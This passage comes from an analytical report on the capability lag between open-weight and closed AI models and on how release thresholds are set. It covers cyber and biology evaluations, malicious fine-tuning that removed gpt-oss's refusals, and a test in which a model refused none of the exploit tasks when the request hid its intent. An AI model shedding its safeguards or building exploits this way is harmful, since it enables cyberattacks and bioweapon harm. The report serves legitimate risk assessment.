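where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores together. For example, take a benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.1. A model with C = 150 should score 50%, and one with C = 158 should score 69%. On a harder benchmark with D = 165, the same two models should score 18% and 33%. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models link their tests.

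The result is one number per model on an arbitrary scale, with GPT-5 at 150. To turn points into months, analysts draw one line for the best closed score so far and another for the best open score, and measure the horizontal distance between them. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post, plots Epoch's scores in this way. The software engineer behind a similar tracker, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the rule as

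lag = D − T

where D is now the open model's release date and T the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as well.

Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.60 on the ECI. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored slightly lower, and Gemini 3 Pro passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.45, so K2.6 was at least five months behind closed models. This estimate is rough because Epoch's confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28. At the bottom of that range, K2.6 would be weaker than GPT-5, which was eight months old. At the top, it would be stronger than GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. Some of the error probably affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison, but a lag estimated from a single model still needs a wide margin of error.

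Average gaps are steadier. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Its earlier estimate was three months, or 7 points.

The four-month lag and the 8-point gap do not match very well. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. This mismatch may be partly because closed scores rise in jumps. A closed model that overshoots an open model's score counts as the first to reach it, although steady progress would have reached that score earlier. Some models also trail by more than the average. GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, scored almost the same as GPT-5, which was eight months older. Four months is therefore probably at the short end of what these data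 support.

### Why the estimates differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the lag as "less than one year" in one place and "approximately one year" in another. Only the first could describe a lag of four months, so someone planning defences would want to know which to use.

Estimates from other tests vary almost as much. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones. Yaroslavvb applied his rule to an index from the company Artificial Analysis. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data for a general figure, while AISI ran its own cyber tests for its July 2026 study. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes a separate cyber index.

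| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months |
| AISI, trends report | General | 4–8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
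| CAISI, July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 only | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 only | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

CAISI did not state its lags in months. The figures here come from the release dates of the closed models it judged similar to GLM-5.2, which were GPT-5.2 for general ability and Claude Opus 4.6 for cyber.

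The most informative difference in the table is between public and private tests. When questions are public, a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model then scores better than it performs on new work. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. The tests involve different tasks, so training on public questions may not explain all of the difference. Still, an index made mostly from public benchmarks is likely to make open models look closer to closed models than they are.

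### The lag in cyber skills

AISI's July estimate matters most for proliferation, because it concerns a specific dangerous ability and the institute ran the tests itself. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for people with a general technical background to problems for security experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

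AISI also tested the models on simulated networks. One, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the leading cyber models even when it was released. AISI gives the networks less weight because it has few of them, and because a model may get stuck if it plans poorly over many steps, even if it has the hacking skills.

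The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not tune the tests to get the best performance from them. The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run in the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A lag in months doesn't account for price, but an attacker who can make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude may not need the better model.

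The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks and placed it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it, so the comparison of the two models' cyber capabilities is incomplete. Opus's lead is also of little use to people its safeguards block.

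GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI gave it, even with a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, without stating a criminal purpose. A misuser can therefore get this help by not mentioning a bad intention.

The newest comparison is harder to interpret because two measures give different results. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it about five months earlier. Epoch's cyber index places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview. Both findings could be right, because a model can acquire one important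 skill while remaining weaker overall. The first appearance of a skill may matter more to defenders than an average. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in the answer.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date", that both closed models had broken into its most difficult simulated network in every completed run. Adding AISI's figure of four to seven months for the lag gives a rough estimate of April to July 2027 for an open model of similar ability. The window could start sooner, because the lag should be counted from a closed model's release, which came before the report.

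This is an extrapolation, not AISI's forecast. The institute had warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large gains that closed models made from April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra came after those gains. The December test also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so an equally capable open model might fail against a well-run company network. AISI had also switched off the safeguards, but this matters less for open models because anyone with the weights can do the same.

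### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have open ones of similar strength. The idea is older than these measurements. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that as training becomes cheaper, more groups can reach a given level of ability, while the biggest spenders usually reach new levels first. Governments could therefore learn about a danger from the leaders and prepare before everyone else catches up. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, called this interval an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argued that society should use it to build defences because trying to stop the spread permanently would fail.

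*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what such preparation might consist of. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given ability at a given level of spread. Some measures avoid a harmful use, for example by making it illegal or difficult. Others defend against it once someone tries, or remedy the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a hospital, these could be penalties for attackers, patched software, and backups that let the hospital keep working. Özcan and colleagues would combine the two approaches by tying the degree of openness to demonstrated safety and investing in preparedness.

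Whether a lag is long enough depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose hospitals need twelve months to replace vulnerable equipment, and open models acquire the relevant skill five months after closed models do. The hospitals would be exposed for seven months. With a nine-month lag, they would be exposed for three. A software company that can patch in six weeks would be safe in either case. AISI's figures cover only cyber skills, and the institute cautions against applying them to anything else. In biology, where defences may involve vaccines or ventilation, even a much longer lag could be too short.

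There is some evidence about how defenders have used the time. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But finding a flaw protects no one until somebody fixes it. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Even a fix can create a short-lived danger. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

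Governments have been slow as well. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were delaying preparations, as the leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

The lag in months can also change without any change in danger. If a closed developer makes a breakthrough tomorrow, existing open models fall further behind, but none of them becomes safer. If progress speeds up, the same lag means a larger gap in capability. Four months is 4.7 ECI points at 14 points a year and 9.3 at twice that pace, so defenders would face a bigger change with the same notice.

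The lag also depends partly on what closed developers do. US officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If distillation is an important reason for the short lag, then open developers can start catching up once a closed model is offered to the public, and limiting access to it could give defenders more time. The same delay would keep the new abilities from researchers and small firms that need to run a model themselves, and a figure in months does not measure how much the wait would harm them.

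## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss and later release thresholds

Most of the tests behind the lag estimates measured open models as their developers had released them. That can understate the danger, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. Before OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model to be as harmful as possible and measures the result.

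Earlier open releases had usually included figures on how often the model refused unsafe requests. These figures measure the model as released, not what it can do after people modify it. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored above the human expert baseline.

### Playing the misuser

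Wallace and colleagues concentrated on biology and cybersecurity. They trained the model further to stop refusing unsafe requests, by rewarding it for complying. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general ability. They also tried to make it more skilled in each field by training it on relevant problems, with access to a web browser and, for cybersecurity, a computer to work on. OpenAI kept the resulting models private and published only an outline of the training.

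The test was demanding by the standards of the time. It assumed an attacker who knows machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI also used its own training software, which few outsiders could have matched in 2025.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model, o3. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, and it also compared the fine-tuned model with human experts.

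The relevant threshold was "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model is High if it could "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". In biology, that means giving novices enough help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create a known biological threat. OpenAI used o3 as a reference point because it had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields. A model weaker than o3 should therefore also be below High, provided the judgement about o3 was correct.

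### The scores

OpenAI ran four main biology tests. The expert scores in this table are not all of one kind, as explained below it.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | About level with all three |
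| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on specialists' unwritten know-how | 80% | Below | 1 point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Significantly above all three |

The one-point lead over o3 is uncertain. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used the release version of the model rather than a near-final one, ranks o3 first on that test as well.

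Whether the models beat the experts also depends on how the experts are scored. The 80% for Tacit Knowledge comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model OpenAI tested beat that. The scores of 54% and 36.4% are 80th-percentile scores, so by that measure the models had passed the experts on Tacit Knowledge but not on finding errors in procedures.

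SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

Fine-tuning did little to improve gpt-oss at cybersecurity. OpenAI used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string. On the professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. Fine-tuning could not help by removing refusals, because the original gpt-oss had never refused a cyber task. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up too early on promising approaches.

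They also estimated what persistence could achieve. An attacker who fails can try again, so they fitted the scores to the formula

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success in one attempt, k the number of attempts and α how far the attempts are independent of each other. With p at 10%, for example, twelve fully independent attempts (α = 1) would solve 72% of challenges. If the model tends to fail in the same way each time, so that α is 0.5, they would solve only 31%. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues estimated that reaching 75% on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. An attacker who is searching public source code for flaws on a private machine may be able to afford that many. One who is trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably can't.

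### A release rule without benefits

To assess the effects of releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and answered no to the first question. OpenAI also answered no to the second.

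Wallace and colleagues say only that their results contributed to the decision, and OpenAI describes the classification of a model as a holistic judgement. But as far as the tests guided the decision, the two questions amount to a rule:

release if C < T and C − E is small

where C is the model's capability after malicious fine-tuning, T the High threshold and E the capability of the best open model already available.

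The rule does not count a model's benefits. It would give the same result for two models with the same C, even if one gave good medical advice in forty languages and the other wrote only advertising slogans. OpenAI did have evidence about usefulness, since gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6% on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, close to o3's score. OpenAI also suggested that open models could matter especially in global health, where privacy and cost are often obstacles. None of this bears on either question. METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator that reviewed the methods of OpenAI's gpt-oss test, likewise did not assess the merits of releasing the weights.

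Whether gpt-oss would significantly advance open models also depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better. While the tests were under way, other developers released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. After including those models, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. The same model might have failed that test if compared with DeepSeek R1 alone. This is a real example of the moving baseline in the marginal risk debate. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach High without any one of them making a clear jump. The High threshold guards against that as long as it stays fixed.

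Neither comparison was like for like, and the errors run in opposite directions. OpenAI did not fine-tune its rivals' models, so it probably underestimated what a misuser could get from them and exaggerated how far gpt-oss was ahead, which errs on the side of caution. The version of o3 without refusals represents a closed model whose safeguards a misuser has completely defeated. Wallace and colleagues call it an upper bound. Real misusers of a closed service face filters and bans, so using this version as the closed alternative understates how much open release changes. OpenAI did not include the exact counterfactual, gpt-oss itself as a hosted service with safeguards, in its comparisons.

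Outsiders can't check the threshold either. METR urged OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could recommend only steps that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight.

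The missing criteria matter because much of the evidence for the "below High" verdict in biology came from one kind of task, laboratory troubleshooting. METR noted that o3 had already exceeded the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, with ProtocolQA the exception. An outside reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI sensibly kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap, and added TroubleshootingBench, which tests a similar skill on material that is not online.

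The tests also don't match the definition of High, which concerns what a novice could do with the model's help. They compare the model's answers with those of scientists who hold doctorates. A model could be worse than an expert at correcting a procedure and still help a beginner a great deal, or it could outscore the experts and be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

### What the test could miss

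OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the methods of mid-2025. People who downloaded the weights still have them and can apply any method invented since. This is the most serious limit on testing an open model before release, whereas the developer of a closed model can repeat the test every year and withdraw the model if the result changes.

Later training methods could make the same weights more capable. Wallace and colleagues tried several alternatives to their main method in cybersecurity, and none added more than four percentage points. This suggests that the techniques they knew could not have improved gpt-oss much further in that area. They concede that their training data were small and patchy, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws.

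A misuser could also teach the model what OpenAI had left out. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the original training data and roughly halved the amount of some biology data. In OpenAI's comparison, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The reduction therefore seems to have removed little capability, and restoring the data might not add much. Other filters seem to have worked much better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning dangerous biology as the usual post-training methods did. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering may explain the difference.

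*Better tools around the model* could also help. OpenAI gave the model a browser, a terminal and a simple program to run them. Other researchers had already shown that systems do better at hacking when they split a task among several copies of a model and track their progress. This is especially relevant to the 0% score on simulated networks, because better software might reduce the model's poor planning and time management. That score was soon out of date anyway, as AISI found within a year that open models could complete many steps of an attack on a simulated network.

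*Misusers with more resources* were outside the test. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. The difference between this case and OpenAI's imagined attacker is small. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 graphics processors, which at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour is $4.2 million, itself a seven-figure sum. Failed experiments, data and staff would add a lot, but computing costs alone do not clearly separate someone who can fine-tune the model from someone who can train one like it.

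Not everyone who wants to misuse a model has to pay to fine-tune it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and point out that the more capable groups can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for the less capable ones to use.

These gaps mean that "worst case" in the study's title is too strong. The test gives a lower bound on the worst case, because someone misusing the model could get at least as much capability from it as OpenAI did. OpenAI says the same about its cyber results, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

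Even so, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning before release. In a review published in May 2026 by RAND, an American research institute, Paskov and colleagues argue that developers mostly rely on evaluation practices that were designed for closed models and overlook the particular risks of open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" practices instead (PE1 to PE4). Only one of the 37 model families they reviewed met all four, and a release threshold is of little use to a developer that has not done the tests needed to apply it.

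### Red lines, yellow lines and four dimensions

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework intended to give open-weight developers a common procedure. Z.AI makes the GLM models, including GLM-5.2, whose cyber skills were only months behind those of closed models. It therefore has both practical experience and an interest in rules it can meet.

Tse and colleagues take their basic limits from a more general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Red lines* are outcomes nobody should accept, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and large-scale manipulation. *Yellow lines* are early-warning signs, and a model that crosses one needs stronger protections. Their own framework adds an argument about how much safety margin open weights need, and it considers four dimensions.

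- *Deployment environment* is where and how people run the model, including the laws, users and oversight around it.
- *Threat source* is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, from a criminal to a faulty integration.
- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do. For an open model, this means what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning it.
- *Societal resilience* is a society's capacity to withstand the harm and recover, for example through better network security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

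A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what resilience can absorb. Whether a given model is acceptable can therefore change over time. Tse and colleagues want developers to decide this by overall judgement. They provide no formula and no score for any dimension.

Tse and colleagues base their case for stricter triggers on the dimensions. A closed developer's controls reduce some of the risk from a dangerous skill. Publishing the weights removes those controls and makes the model available to every type of misuser at once. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The argument for a lower threshold is convincing, but they do not specify in the framework how much lower it should be. However, they also acknowledge that the safeguards of closed services sometimes fail, and that defenders who can run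 and adapt a model themselves may make society more resilient. They suggest that the triggers for open models could rise over time if volunteers become good at finding threats.

A developer who sets a stricter trigger for open models and also tests them after malicious fine-tuning needs to avoid counting the same danger twice. In an invented example, a closed service becomes unacceptable at a score of 70 on some test of dangerous skill, and the trigger for open models is 60. An open model that scores 55 as released and 66 after malicious fine-tuning would pass on the first score but fail on the second. Tse and colleagues apply the lower trigger to capability as released, partly because people can modify open models. Testing after malicious fine-tuning already accounts for that part of the margin. The developer still needs a smaller margin for the loss of monitoring and for future methods.

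Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society at the same time, so a developer cannot release them only where hospitals have secure networks. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether it should reflect the resilience of the average country, the developer's own country or the least prepared one, and these could lead to very different thresholds.

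The final verdict is one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights with ordinary documentation and follow-up. In the yellow zone, it restricts or stages access, for instance by letting vetted researchers use the model first or offering it through an API while it considers publication. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remaining measures are those that hosting sites, defenders and others can take.

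Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Before publishing the weights, Z.AI let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened its API. They don't report the test results or assign the model to a zone, so the example shows that a developer can delay an open release for safety testing, but not how the thresholds would have applied to the model.

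### Benefits in the framework

Tse and colleagues write more about the benefits of open release than OpenAI does in its study. They list four: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and innovation, and a broader distribution of power and gains. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these may outweigh the added risk. They tell developers to weigh the added risk of open release against its added benefit, which is the right comparison in principle.

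But they offer no method for it. The framework has no unit or scale for measuring benefits, and no worked example in which a benefit changes a decision. Its descriptions of the three zones refer only to the risk that remains after safeguards. Tse and colleagues accept that people with different tolerances for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model.

Benefits can influence the threshold only through societal resilience. If open weights help security teams repair software faster, society can absorb more risk and the threshold rises. The framework lists other benefits, such as helping farmers, teachers or chemists, but they do not affect the threshold unless they also improve defence.

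### What a threshold takes for granted

A threshold is easier to apply than an estimate of net effect because the developer doesn't have to convert epidemics, software savings and political power into one unit. A company can also commit to a threshold before it has a finished model and waiting customers, when holding back is easier. If the threshold is public, outsiders can check whether the company kept to it. OpenAI loses this advantage by keeping its criteria private.

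The weighing still has to happen somewhere, and with a threshold it happens when somebody chooses the number. Suppose that the harm added by opening a model depends on its score c on a test of dangerous skill, and doubles with every ten points:

added harm = 2^((c − 50)/10)

The added harm is then 2 at a score of 60, 4 at 70 and 8 at 80. If opening the model would add a benefit of 4, release is worthwhile up to a score of 70, and if the benefit is 8, up to 80. Someone who sets the threshold at 70 has implicitly valued the benefit at 4.

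A fixed threshold also applies the same limit to every model, regardless of its benefits. If the limit is 70, a model that scores 69 and adds a benefit of 1 passes, even though its release causes a net loss of about 2.7. A model that scores 71 and adds a benefit of 10 fails, although releasing it would have produced a net gain of about 5.7. The rule works well only if models with similar dangers have similar benefits, and nobody has shown that they do.

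Few people would dispute that no benefit could justify a deliberate pandemic. Red lines for publishing model weights still involve a trade-off, because a developer is deciding how much added risk of such a catastrophe to accept, using a test score as evidence of that risk. Reducing the added risk to zero would mean publishing no capable models at all. Any less cautious limit accepts some chance of disaster in return for the benefits of publishing, and how large a chance to accept is a matter of risk tolerance.

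Setting a default for doubtful cases involves the same choice. NTIA let weights remain public while the evidence was inconclusive, whereas Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on evidence of safety. The two approaches would treat an uncertain result in opposite ways, even with the same tests and threshold.

The effect of OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether a model's weights are open. In July 2025 the company treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and released it with additional safeguards. A determined user could remove any safeguards from an open-weight model at the same level, so for open weights High works more like a prohibition. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need new protections to keep releasing weights safely. If those protections do not arrive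 in time, a developer has to stop publishing its best models or raise the limit. Test scores are not enough to make that choice, because it depends on how valuable the releases are.

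## Expert forecasts and models of biological attack

Thresholds such as OpenAI's High apply to test scores, which don't measure how many people might die. Anyone weighing the danger of a release against its benefits needs to know how much more likely an epidemic becomes as AI models get better at biology. In 2025, one research group asked experts that question, and a researcher elsewhere built a risk model to answer it. A randomized trial then tested the assumption, relevant to both, that an AI model with high biology scores makes beginners better at laboratory work.

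### The 2025 survey

The largest survey of expert opinion, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, came out in July 2025. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under various assumptions about what large language models (LLMs) would be able to do. According to TIME, they answered between December 2024 and February 2025.

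| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on suppliers of genetic material | 0.4% |

The second and third rows seem inconsistent. The median expert assigned a higher risk to a good test score than to half of all non-experts actually being able to make the virus, even though the test score is weaker evidence of danger. The gap is small, and a median of 46 answers is noisy. The respondents evidently couldn't distinguish finely between such low probabilities, so it is safer to read both figures as "several times the baseline" than as measurements.

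The survey also gives no expected number of deaths, because it counts an epidemic that kills 100,001 people the same as one that kills 50 million. It supports only a lower bound, which assumes 100,000 deaths per epidemic and comes to 300 expected deaths a year at an annual probability of 0.3%, or 1,500 at 1.5%.

The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is the relevant figure for open release, but it is easy to misread. In its key findings, the institute attributes the fall to anti-jailbreaking measures by AI companies and a legal duty on suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The memo mentions only later that the first measure included a requirement for frontier models to be proprietary, with closed weights. The respondents judged closed weights and anti-jailbreaking together, so their answers don't show how much of the fall is due to closed weights. That share might be very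 small if most of the fall came from screening, which applies whichever model a customer has used.

Combining the two was sensible because each has little effect without the other. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* similarly concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security when capable, permissive open models are available. To isolate the effect of openness, the institute would have had to hold the other protections fixed and ask for estimates of the risk with and without an open model of the same ability.

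### Six parameters and a simulation

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) goes as far as estimating deaths. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), modelled attacks in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He left out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, so his total covers only part of the biological risk. His baseline isn't comparable with the survey's 0.3%, which covers more kinds of perpetrator but only larger epidemics.

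The model multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths a year = (A × L × O × R × E, added up over three groups of people) × D

- *A* is the number of people in a group. The groups are about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others.
- *L* is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
- *O* is the share of those who could carry out the rest of a plan without anyone stopping them.
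- *R* is the share who would try in a given year, which Righetti puts at well under one person per million in every group.
- *E* is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, about 20%.
- *D* is the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

Righetti drew on past cases, interviews, data on historical epidemics and the survey described above, but most of the final values are his own judgement. He gave each value a range, then had a computer pick a number from each range and multiply them together, 100,000 times. The published results are the medians and 90% ranges of those runs. Multiplying the rounded central values gives different answers because the ranges are lopsided.

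Righetti then supposed that AI had passed two tests. In one, a trial shows that it raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza from 1% to 11%. In the other, it helps graduates write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. With no new safeguards, the number of people able to make a known virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000 (90% range 1,200 to 305,000). The risk grows less than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable belong to groups that he thinks are less likely to try.

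Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates.

| Who estimated | Annual chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year | Deaths added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.0% | 2,000 → 14,000 | 12,000 |
| All 11 reviewers (median) | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 | 6,000 |
| The six experts alone (median) | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 | 2,000 |

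Righetti describes the reviewers' medians as similar to his own, which is fair given ranges this wide. But the values in the last column, which a decision about safeguards depends on, differ by a factor of six. The reviewers had read his reasoning and numbers first, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. Even so, some pairs of reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap.

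Righetti valued each life at about $8.75 million, a figure from the US emergency-management agency. The 12,000 added deaths then come to about $100 billion a year, without counting illness or economic disruption. At the same value per life, the reviewers' figure of 6,000 deaths would come to about $50 billion and the experts' 2,000 to under $20 billion.

The figure of 14,000 deaths is a median, but an expected loss is strictly a mean, which can be much higher when a distribution has a long upper tail. If the results follow a lognormal curve, the shape Righetti assumed for several inputs, a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 puts the mean at roughly four times the median, or more than 50,000 deaths a year. Someone who wants to minimise average deaths should use the mean, but it depends heavily on the few worst simulated runs, which have the least evidence behind them. Righetti found the same sensitivity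 in the historical data, where leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths cuts the average toll from 1–4.5 million to 0.4–1.1 million.

The most uncertain input is the graduates' willingness to attack, which is separate from AI ability. The median stayed below 10,000 deaths a year when Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their willingness to attack, to one person in a million. It passed 100,000 when he raised both. He thinks it plausible that people will be more inclined to try if they expect to succeed, so he doubled the graduates' rate of attempts in the AI scenario. No test of an AI model can check that assumption, and Righetti lists radicalisation rates among the weakest parts of his evidence.

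The model has no variable for openness either. Its AI scenario assumes no new safeguards, which is closer to an open model than to a well-guarded closed one. The marginal risk of opening a particular model would be only part of the 12,000 deaths. If safeguards on a closed version stopped 80% of the added harm and no substitute existed, opening the model would account for 9,600 deaths a year. If an equally capable open model were already in circulation, it would account for almost none. The $100 billion is therefore an estimate of the harm from the capability, and comparing it directly with the economic benefits of open weights could overstate the harm from openness.

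### A trial with beginners

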